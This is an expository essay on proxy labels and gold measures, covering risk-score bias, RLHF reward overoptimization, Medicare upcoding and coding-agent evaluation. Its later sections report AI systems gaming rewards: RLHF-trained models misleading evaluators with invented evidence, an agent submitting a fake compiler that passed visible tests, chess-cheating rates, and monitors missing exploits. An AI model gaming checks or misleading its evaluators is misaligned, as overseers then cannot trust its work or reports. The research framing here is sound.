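Criminal justice has no gold measure comparable to the blood test in surveys. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the tools that estimate this are trained on arrest data. Minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offenses, so some researchers recommend checking the tools against arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion.

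Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that advice in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as either Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
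|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

A tool that predicted arrests for robbery and assault would tend to understate offending by Black defendants relative to White ones, which is the reverse of what people usually expect.

Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But about half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders happened in Memphis, compared with only 5% of those by White offenders, so the statewide arrest rate is much lower for Black offenders.

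If two people, one in each city, are equally likely to commit an assault, the one in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested for it. A risk score that correctly predicted arrests would rate that person as much more dangerous, and it would still pass a calibration test based on arrests.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police records don't show which is right, because they contain little about effort or cooperation. When the researchers used a statistical model to try to isolate the effect of an offender's race, the direction of the effect depended on the sample of crimes.

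Police records can't serve as the missing gold measure either, because they omit unreported crimes. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes nationally. If that rate applied to simple assaults in Memphis, only about 10% would have led to an arrest. The records may also contain false accusations and wrongful arrests.

Surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered don't depend on police records, so they are a more independent measure. In these surveys, the racial makeup of violent offenders roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crimes. This match persuaded some researchers that arrests were close to unbiased, but Fogliato and colleagues point out that two groups can have similar arrest rates on average while the rates vary widely by place and type of crime. The surveys also don't identify offenders, so an auditor can compare them with arrest totals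 but not with an individual's risk score.

One way around the problem is to train a model on one proxy and test it on several others, a method that Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. Courts, for instance, record missed hearings and several kinds of re-arrest. Agreement between proxies is reassuring when different processes produced them, but much less so when they all depend on the same police department.

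Some offenses, such as speeding, do leave independent evidence, though nobody has comparable evidence on assault. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites a study that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how often people were speeding. The number of speeding tickets still varied between neighborhoods after the researchers adjusted for this estimate.

### When more information makes a score worse

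If nobody can measure the true outcome, a developer can at least avoid inputs that are likely to carry the label's bias into the score. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel worked out when a developer should exclude an input.

Suppose a model predicts arrests, and a developer considers adding the defendant's neighborhood to it. The new input will raise some people's predictions and lower others'. Call this adjustment a, and let Y stand for actual offending. Adding the input changes the model's average squared error in predicting Y by

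Var(a) − 2 Cov(a, Y)

The first term is the error added by changing the predictions, and the second is the error removed when they change in the right direction. If arrests were a perfect record of offending, the covariance would equal Var(a), so the error would always fall by Var(a). With a biased label, the covariance can be much smaller. If it is zero or negative, the new input makes the predictions of offending worse, even though it improves the predictions of arrest.

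This leads to a simple rule for models in which the new input has a linear effect, which is to leave the input out if it goes with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse, among people who are alike on everything else in the model. The rule is cautious, because the formula shows that the input does harm whenever the covariance is less than half of Var(a).

An example shows how an input can point in opposite directions. Imagine two neighborhoods where people commit four offenses a year on average, with the same variation from person to person. Police make an arrest for half of the offenses in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. Take people from each who had two arrests last year. If individual offending rates follow a gamma distribution with a variance of 8, and offenses and arrests occur at random, we can expect the following next year:

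| Share of offenses leading to arrest | Expected arrests | Expected offenses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 5.3 |

Among people with the same arrest record, those in a heavily policed neighborhood will go on to have more arrests but commit fewer offenses than those in a lightly policed one, because it took fewer offenses to get that record. A model that used neighborhood to predict arrests would therefore rank the group that commits fewer offenses as the higher risk.

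A developer can check only half of the rule from data, because arrests are on record but offending is not. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore simulated offending. They took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county and generated future offenses for each person from age, past arrests and an assumed effect of living in a heavily policed area. The model without location did better when people from such areas were assumed to be less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and the model with location did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend. A developer can use the simulation to decide whether to include location under each assumption, but it can't show which assumption is true, so it can't replace a gold measure.

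Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also applied the idea to health care, where a gold measure of sorts exists. They trained two models to predict future costs, using a synthetic version of hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The synthetic data imitate the statistical patterns in the real records without revealing anyone's identity. One model used all 150 available predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described patients' current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic illnesses the following year.

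The smaller model found more of these patients at every program size, and it selected more Black patients too. It still predicted cost, so a hospital that couldn't obtain a better label could improve its program by dropping some inputs. But the test again relied on diagnosed illnesses. A model that uses only recorded health conditions will naturally do well at predicting recorded conditions, and neither model could find patients whose illnesses no doctor had recorded.

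### Need or benefit?

Even a perfect record of illness might be the wrong gold measure for a care program. A hospital wants to enroll the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and they may not be the sickest. Suppose one patient will have five serious flare-ups next year with or without the program, while another will have three without it and one with it. Only the second patient would benefit, even though the first is sicker.

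Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that this kind of mismatch is common in medicine. Labels record what happened, while doctors usually want to know what would happen under some other condition, such as a different treatment. Tal calls the resulting error target specification bias, and it remains even when every label is correct.

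His main example is a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A system that learned simple rules from the data predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The data recorded the deaths correctly, but asthma patients survived more often because doctors had treated them more aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction would have sent asthma patients home when they were the ones who most needed to stay.

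The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care. Tal compares this hypothetical risk to the definition of the second, which refers to an undisturbed cesium atom. No laboratory can isolate an atom completely, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and report the uncertainty. Tal recommends that developers of medical software do the same.

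However, equal care would be a poor ideal for the hospital program. Asthma patients look healthier in the data than they would under equal care because they got more care. Patients who got too little care look sicker than they would under equal care, so predicting their health as if care were equal would lower their scores and could exclude them from a program meant to help them. The relevant comparison for this decision is between each patient's health with and without the program. Tal's account allows this comparison, since he says decision makers must specify what should stay equal.

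Guerdan and colleagues attribute the difference between a label and its intended target to five sources of bias, all of which could affect the care program.

| Source of bias | How it could arise in the care program |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Recorded costs or diagnoses differ from patients' actual needs |
| Intervention effects | The program improves the health of the people it enrolls, so they look less needy afterward |
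| Selective labels | Nobody sees how enrolled patients would have done without the program, or how the others would have done with it |
| Selection bias | Past enrollment favored some kinds of patients, so there is little evidence about the rest |
| Confounding | Doctors chose patients using information that isn't in the data but also affects their health |

The hospital audit mainly tested for measurement error. The researchers also checked for intervention effects and ruled out a large one. They had no measure of benefit, and measuring it would require dealing with the other three sources as well.

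The auditors reply that they judged the algorithm by the standard its users had already adopted, since health systems assume that need is a good guide to benefit. If that assumption holds, the audit's conclusion about need also applies to benefit. If it doesn't, the case for predicting cost is no stronger, since nobody has shown that expensive patients benefit most either.

If benefit is proportional to the number of diagnosed conditions within each group, the program would have to do about 21% less good per condition for Black patients at the enrollment threshold for the two groups to benefit equally. The audit contains no evidence of that. The Black patients' higher blood pressure and blood sugar suggest that their illnesses were less well controlled, which extra primary care might help with.

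A hospital could measure how much patients benefit from enrolling in a program by randomly choosing whom to enroll from among those with similar scores, then comparing their later health with that of the patients it didn't choose. Random tax audits measure underreporting in much the same way. Programs with more eligible patients than places could do this without enrolling fewer people.

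## How well does a gold reward model stand in for people?

A gold reward model is much more like its proxy than a blood test is like a hospital bill. It labels the proxy's training data and is usually the same kind of model. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment left out annotators' mistakes and deliberate manipulation by the policy. They also warned that the results might not apply to training with human feedback, because reward models' scores are correlated with one another. That correlation could make a proxy look better than it is.

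### Judges with a shared origin

Developers make a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on comparisons. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and all the proxies were GPT-3 models. If pretraining leaves such models with similar biases, a proxy will match the gold model more easily than it would match people. For example, if both tend to overrate confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident will raise both scores, and the graph will show an improvement that human judges might not see.

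In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

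These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reward models rated a response more highly when the one that picked it had the same pretraining as they did. Larger models showed the same gap.

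Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two judges of their reinforcement learning policies. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The other was PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on that data, and its judgements showed more overoptimization. Because both judges were models, the comparison doesn't show how closely either matched human judgements. It does suggest that a judge closely related to the proxies underestimates overoptimization, and that the 2022 experiment may have done so too.

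The lack of noise in the 2022 labels probably had a similar effect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

Other features of the experiment could have made overoptimization look worse than it would be with people. A gold reward model can be unreliable on unusual responses, so its score might drop when a policy starts to write in an odd style that people wouldn't mind. The proxies were also smaller than many developers would use, and they received no new comparisons during training. There is no good estimate of how all these effects balance.

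Using different developers' models for the gold model and the proxies probably reduces the problem of shared pretraining. Aouad and colleagues, for example, based their gold model on Llama and their proxies on Qwen. But different developers' models still learn from much of the same public text.

### When people were the judges

OpenAI researchers tested overoptimization with human judges two years before the gold-model experiment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, with paid labelers choosing between pairs of summaries.

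To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, the researchers trained policies with different KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers liked them less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

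The policies ranged up to about 250 nats from the starting point. Stiennon and colleagues plotted the turning point but did not state its value. They kept their final policies, trained against a later reward model, at 14 and 18 nats.

This is good evidence that the rise and fall of the gold score isn't just an artifact of using a model as the judge. But it comes from one task and one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, so it can't confirm the 2022 formulas or show that a gold model's score peaks at the same point as human preference.

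The experiment also could not detect a mistake that labelers made both when they supplied the training data and when they judged the results. Stiennon and colleagues knew of this danger because labelers in an earlier summarization project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. They therefore gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The labelers were evidently a good substitute for the researchers, but both groups could still overlook the same faults.

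### Checking human approval against correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks on which errors in people's judgements could be measured. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

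The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

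The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

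| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the increase. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings.

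Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540), so they didn't become careless. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In form, this experiment is an audit of the human label, and it closely resembles the hospital audit. Approval takes the place of the score, correctness takes the place of illness, and the two groups are outputs from before and after training. A calibration test would ask whether an approved answer is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Let A be the share of answers that evaluators approve, c the share that are correct, and e the evaluators' error rate. Adding A and c counts every answer that is both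 approved and correct twice, and every mistake once, so

share of approved answers that are correct = (A + c − e) / 2A

With the general reward model, about half of the answers were correct both before and after training. Assuming evaluators approved 55% of answers at first, an approved answer had about a 58% chance of being correct before training and about a 51% chance afterward, so approval had become almost no evidence of correctness.

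The evaluators' judgments weren't strong evidence to begin with. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Even before training, evaluators were wrong about more than 40% of the answers, when guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

The programming reward also shows why agreement with people isn't enough to make a good gold measure. Its two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full set of tests, a real measure of correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49. A gold reward model that imitated people perfectly would approve the same faulty programs that people do.

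How often ordinary RLHF has this effect is much less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left more than 85% of the examples without enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward only how plausible an argument sounded.

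Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design, although the original paper doesn't mention it.

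The critique doesn't invalidate the audit of human approval. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the original evaluators had the passage in front of them when they approved the wrong answers. The critique does undermine the claim that standard training produces such answers, at least for the questions. For programming, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment with the full text.

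### Why shared errors survive averaging

If one reward model is unreliable, a developer can train several and combine their scores. Such a group is called an ensemble. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning, and compared three ways to combine the scores:

Mean: the average of the five scores

Worst case: the lowest of the five scores

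Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores

The last two are conservative because they give a response a lower score when the models disagree about it. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. As in the 2022 experiment, a larger gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, but in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

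Neither conservative method led to overoptimization under best-of-n, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. The plain average led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

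These results look very encouraging, but an ensemble can correct only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose reward model i gives a response the score

Rᵢ = H + s + eᵢ

where H is the score people would give it, s is an error that all the models make, and eᵢ is that model's own error. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual errors but leaves s untouched. The variance between the models doesn't contain s either, so a penalty for disagreement can't detect it, and taking the lowest score doesn't remove it. If s and eᵢ are independent and each has a variance of 1, five models reduce the variance of the total error from 2 to 1.2. No number of models can reduce it below 1.

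Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind in models trained on human preference data. Their ensembles did improve on single reward models, and more so when the members had different pretraining. On Reddit summaries, the larger T5 judge rated the best-of-n responses above those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

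But reinforcement learning still produced faults that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the responses in the data for a helpful assistant contained lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the originals. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which helped avoid factual errors but made the summaries less informative.

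Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for close decisions on familiar responses, but that all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. In that case, agreement between the members isn't evidence that they are right.

The choice of gold measure may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, if the gold model had scored lists higher than people would, all five proxies would have learned the same bias. The policy would have written more lists, the gold model would have scored them highly, and the ensemble would have looked successful.

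Later researchers have reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which the members share most of their parameters and differ only in their final layers, and others that average several models' parameters into one. However, members that share more parameters are likely to share more of their errors too.

### Do the curves predict human judgements?

A direct test would fit a curve to gold scores and check whether human judgements, or exact answers, peak at the same distance. Very few studies seem to have done this, even in 2025 and 2026. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies relied on synthetic settings, partly because human evaluation is too slow to provide scores during training. It adds an experiment that uses no gold reward model and instead ranks saved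 versions of each policy by their win rates.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes an experiment that replaces the gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano, but it still doesn't involve people. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. In experiments that use exact answers, such as the one by Yu and colleagues on math problems, accuracy rises and then falls. The rise and fall therefore isn't unique to gold reward models, but these experiments don't test whether a gold model would have predicted where the peak is.

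Researchers more often report how well a reward model agrees with people on ordinary responses. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of stories. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the model agrees with people on what a policy writes after optimization. Agreement also varies a lot by subject and model. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs for which people had a clear preference. The better one picked the human favorite 88% of the time in math and 74% in coding, compared with 71% and 57% for the other.

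A measure can also lose its agreement with people as a policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues found this with ROUGE, an older formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model that had only imitated human examples. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A gold model therefore needs a high agreement rate before optimization, but that rate alone doesn't validate its curve.

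The main argument for gold reward models is still that they take little time and labor to run. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all in about 700 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor. People would need about 100 years of full-time labor to score those 12.5 million responses at one minute each. A fixed model also gives the same response the same score every time, whereas labelers' standards can drift during a project. Other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly if they have the model.

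Measuring people's preferences precisely also takes many judgements. Suppose people prefer one policy's responses to a baseline 60% of the time and another's 57% of the time. Researchers need about 2,200 judgements of each policy to make that difference twice its standard error. A study with 50 points on its graphs would need about 110,000. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons in total, and labelers spent thousands of hours on the training data alone.

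This is a good reason to use gold models for comparing methods, since an error that affects two methods equally won't change their ranking. The comparison is less reliable when one method benefits more than the other from the gold model's errors, as an ensemble might. The same consideration is a weaker reason for never checking the curves against people, because a single curve with ten points would take about 22,000 judgements, roughly a third of the number that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, and a large AI company could easily afford that.

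## Does a gold measure stay reliable once it becomes the target?

A company that paid for 22,000 human judgements of its models' responses would have a good reason to train its next reward model on them, because more data usually improves a proxy. But the company could then no longer use those judgements to check whether the reward model was right.

Overoptimization researchers avoid this problem because they only monitor the gold score and never train a policy on it directly. Fairness auditors who relabel a model take the measure they used to find the fault, such as the number of chronic illnesses, and make it the new target. This may well be right, since illness is a better label than cost for a program meant to help the sick, but the count of illnesses can then no longer serve as an independent check on the model, as it did in the audit.

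### What relabeling uses up

In the hospital audit, the illness test could reveal labeling error because the algorithm had been trained to predict cost. Once a hospital retrains the model to predict diagnosed illnesses, the same test can reveal only learning error. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients than in White patients, the new model will learn to underestimate illness in Black patients and will still pass the test.

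Testing the model on new patients doesn't solve this. In the relabeling experiment, the researchers set aside a third of the data for testing, which is a good way to catch a model that has memorized its training examples. But the same doctors, with the same habits, diagnosed the patients in both parts of the data. Protecting against labeling error requires setting aside a different measure.

In the hospital audit, none of the three new labels included the biomarkers, so an auditor could still use them to check the relabeled model. The auditor would compare blood pressure and blood sugar between Black and White patients with the same score. If Black patients' results were still worse, the new label would still be understating their needs.

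Hospital outcomes, such as emergency visits and admissions, could also serve as a check. The relabeling experiment allows a rough version of this, because it reports the share of avoidable costs from such care that each model's high-risk group accounted for. The share was 18.2% for the model trained on illnesses and 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. Relabeling clearly improved the measure that had become the target, but it didn't improve this one. This is only weak evidence against the new label, because avoidable costs are still costs, and a model trained on cost has an advantage in predicting them. Counting hospital stays instead of dollars would be a fairer test.

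A developer could go further and add blood tests and hospital stays to the label. This would probably improve the label, but it would leave the auditor with even fewer measures to check it against.

### Paying insurers by diagnosis

So far, the diagnoses have stayed the same and only their use has changed. A measure can also become less reliable because the people who produce it gain from raising it. This happens on a large scale in Medicare, the American public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65.

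Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals largely for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, the government instead pays a private insurer a set amount for each person it covers. If that amount were the same for everyone, insurers would do best by avoiding sick people, so Medicare adjusts it with a risk score based partly on recorded diagnoses. In simplified form,

payment = base rate × risk score

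At a hypothetical base rate of $12,000 a year, a diagnosis that adds 0.3 to someone's risk score earns the insurer an extra $3,600 a year, whether or not the person needs more care.

Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated in *Upcoding* that people's risk scores are 6% to 16% higher in Medicare Advantage than they would be in traditional Medicare. They looked at how a county's average risk score changed as more of its residents joined these private plans. Changing insurers shouldn't suddenly make residents sicker, so a rise in the average suggests a change in what doctors and insurers record.

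The latest official estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an agency that advises Congress. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts private plans' risk scores in 2024 about 14% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. For 2026 it projects a difference of about 10%. Medicare then cuts the private plans' scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires, which leaves them about 4% too high:

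1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.04

MedPAC expects this remaining 4% to cost $22 billion in 2026, out of $76 billion in total extra spending on people in private plans. Most of the rest arises because people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans, which can happen without anyone changing a diagnosis.

The difference in scores is shrinking mainly because Medicare has phased in a new formula designed to be less sensitive to how insurers record diagnoses. MedPAC estimates that the formula lowered the difference by 2.9 percentage points in each year from 2024 to 2026. The reductions in 2025 and 2026 should therefore total 5.8 points, but the difference is projected to fall by only about 4 over those two years. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that insurers kept recording more diagnoses in other ways.

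Some of the extra diagnoses are real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out because they have less reason to write down every condition. Others are fraudulent, and MedPAC says that the available data often can't separate the causes. Even accurate extra diagnoses are a problem for an auditor, because two equally sick people will have different records if only one has private coverage.

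The size of the effect is also in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of the federal agency that runs Medicare put the difference in recording at only 1.5% to 2%. Even that estimate implies that diagnoses respond to payment to some degree.

### Who could change the care program's label?

The Medicare figures show that recorded diagnoses rise when insurers get paid for them. They don't show that anyone has manipulated a relabeled care-management model, and there is no public confirmation that a hospital ever used the one Optum helped develop. The incentives would also differ, because a higher risk score brings insurers more money in Medicare Advantage but only moves a patient up a list in a care program.

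Doctors and the staff who code their notes have the most direct influence over such a label. A doctor who wanted a place for a patient could record every condition that might count. If every doctor did this to the same degree, it would make little difference, because a program for the top 3% would still have the same number of places. It matters when only some clinics do it. Suppose patients at two clinics are equally sick and average five recorded conditions, and one clinic starts recording 20% more. Its patients will then average six. That one-condition difference is as large as the one the original audit found between Black and White patients at the enrollment threshold.

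Payment rules could cause this unevenness even if no one considered the care program, because the same diagnosis codes would feed both the insurer's risk score and the program's label. Insurers' practices vary widely. MedPAC found that in 2024, eight Medicare Advantage organizations had average risk scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare levels, while 16% of enrollees in private plans were in organizations whose excess was smaller than the standard cut. A hospital that relabeled its model would therefore need to check whether patients with the same score but different insurers were equally healthy. Blood tests, such as those for blood sugar, would help here too, because recording more diagnoses doesn't change their results.

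### Rewards that a computer can check

AI developers often do something similar to relabeling when they reward a model for passing software tests instead of for human approval, which is a poor guide to whether a program works. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how coding agents, AI systems that carry out software tasks on their own, are usually trained. The agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and earns a reward by passing tests it can't see.

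Such tests can be a good gold measure for programs that nobody wrote to pass them. As a target they have a weakness, because they cover only some of what the program should do. *SpecBench*, a benchmark by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measures how much this matters. It contains 30 programming tasks, from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel. Agents can see one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A second set, which they never see, checks combinations of the same features. The written instructions already require those combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets. The gap is

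gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger on larger tasks. The worst gap was 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the worst gaps.

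Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, but when they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together, as an inexperienced programmer might. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits a lack of skill. The gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents set out to cheat.

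In one of the rare exploits, an agent building a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) first produced a real one that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones. It later produced a fake that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose by the visible score, so it kept the fake.

Other studies count cheating directly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the tracker.

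| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may not be. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing boundaries the agent should have respected, as well as passing a check without doing the task.

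How often models cheat depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In a much-quoted 2025 experiment, the research group Palisade asked models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 88% of runs and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%, according to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026). An honest agent could only lose that game, so we can infer little from these rates about tasks that an agent can do properly.

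None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on checkable rewards. The closest evidence is a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, cited by Zhao and colleagues, in which further reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. But the leading companies' coding models also train mostly on checkable rewards, and some now cheat in only about 1% of Gray Swan's runs, so frequent cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of this kind of training.

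Measurements of how often models cheat can also be wrong. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. The institute used a language model to find cheating in records of the agents' actions, and it treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor could miss cases. Zhao and colleagues describe another test, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of exploits. A monitor with that detection rate and no false alarms would report a true cheating rate of 10% as 6.3%.

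### Watching the true reward without training on it

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, which make a text look like a lawyer's work. During training they also tracked a true reward, which had no effect on the training itself. It was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gave no answer in the required form.

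Over about 15,000 responses, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped answering most of them. It answered 90% before training and 10.9% afterward.

The true reward stayed nearly flat even though the model stopped answering most questions. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 40%, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, for an average of about 0.04. The averages are close because a model that guesses and a model that says nothing get almost the same score. The true reward was independent of the proxy, but tracking it was not enough to detect the collapse, which was obvious from accuracy or the number of questions answered.

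The cause of the collapse is less clear. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, the required answer came at the end, and the proxy rewarded responses longer than the limit allowed. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut off its answers. The proxy rewarded the change in either case. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell which happened, and they ran the experiment only once, with one model.

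They had also designed a warning score to detect text that merely looked expert. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, and by then it was almost the same for every response. The model hadn't been trained on this score, but the score depended mostly on length, which the proxy rewarded, so training on the proxy made it useless as well.

### Keeping a measure in reserve

The practical rule is to keep at least one good measure that isn't used to train models or choose between them. This is stricter than hiding the tests from the agent. When a developer rewards an agent for passing hidden tests, the agent can't read them, but training still favors whatever passes. Those tests are therefore a target, and the held-out measure has to be a separate set. As the legal experiment showed, it also shouldn't depend on the same features as the proxy.

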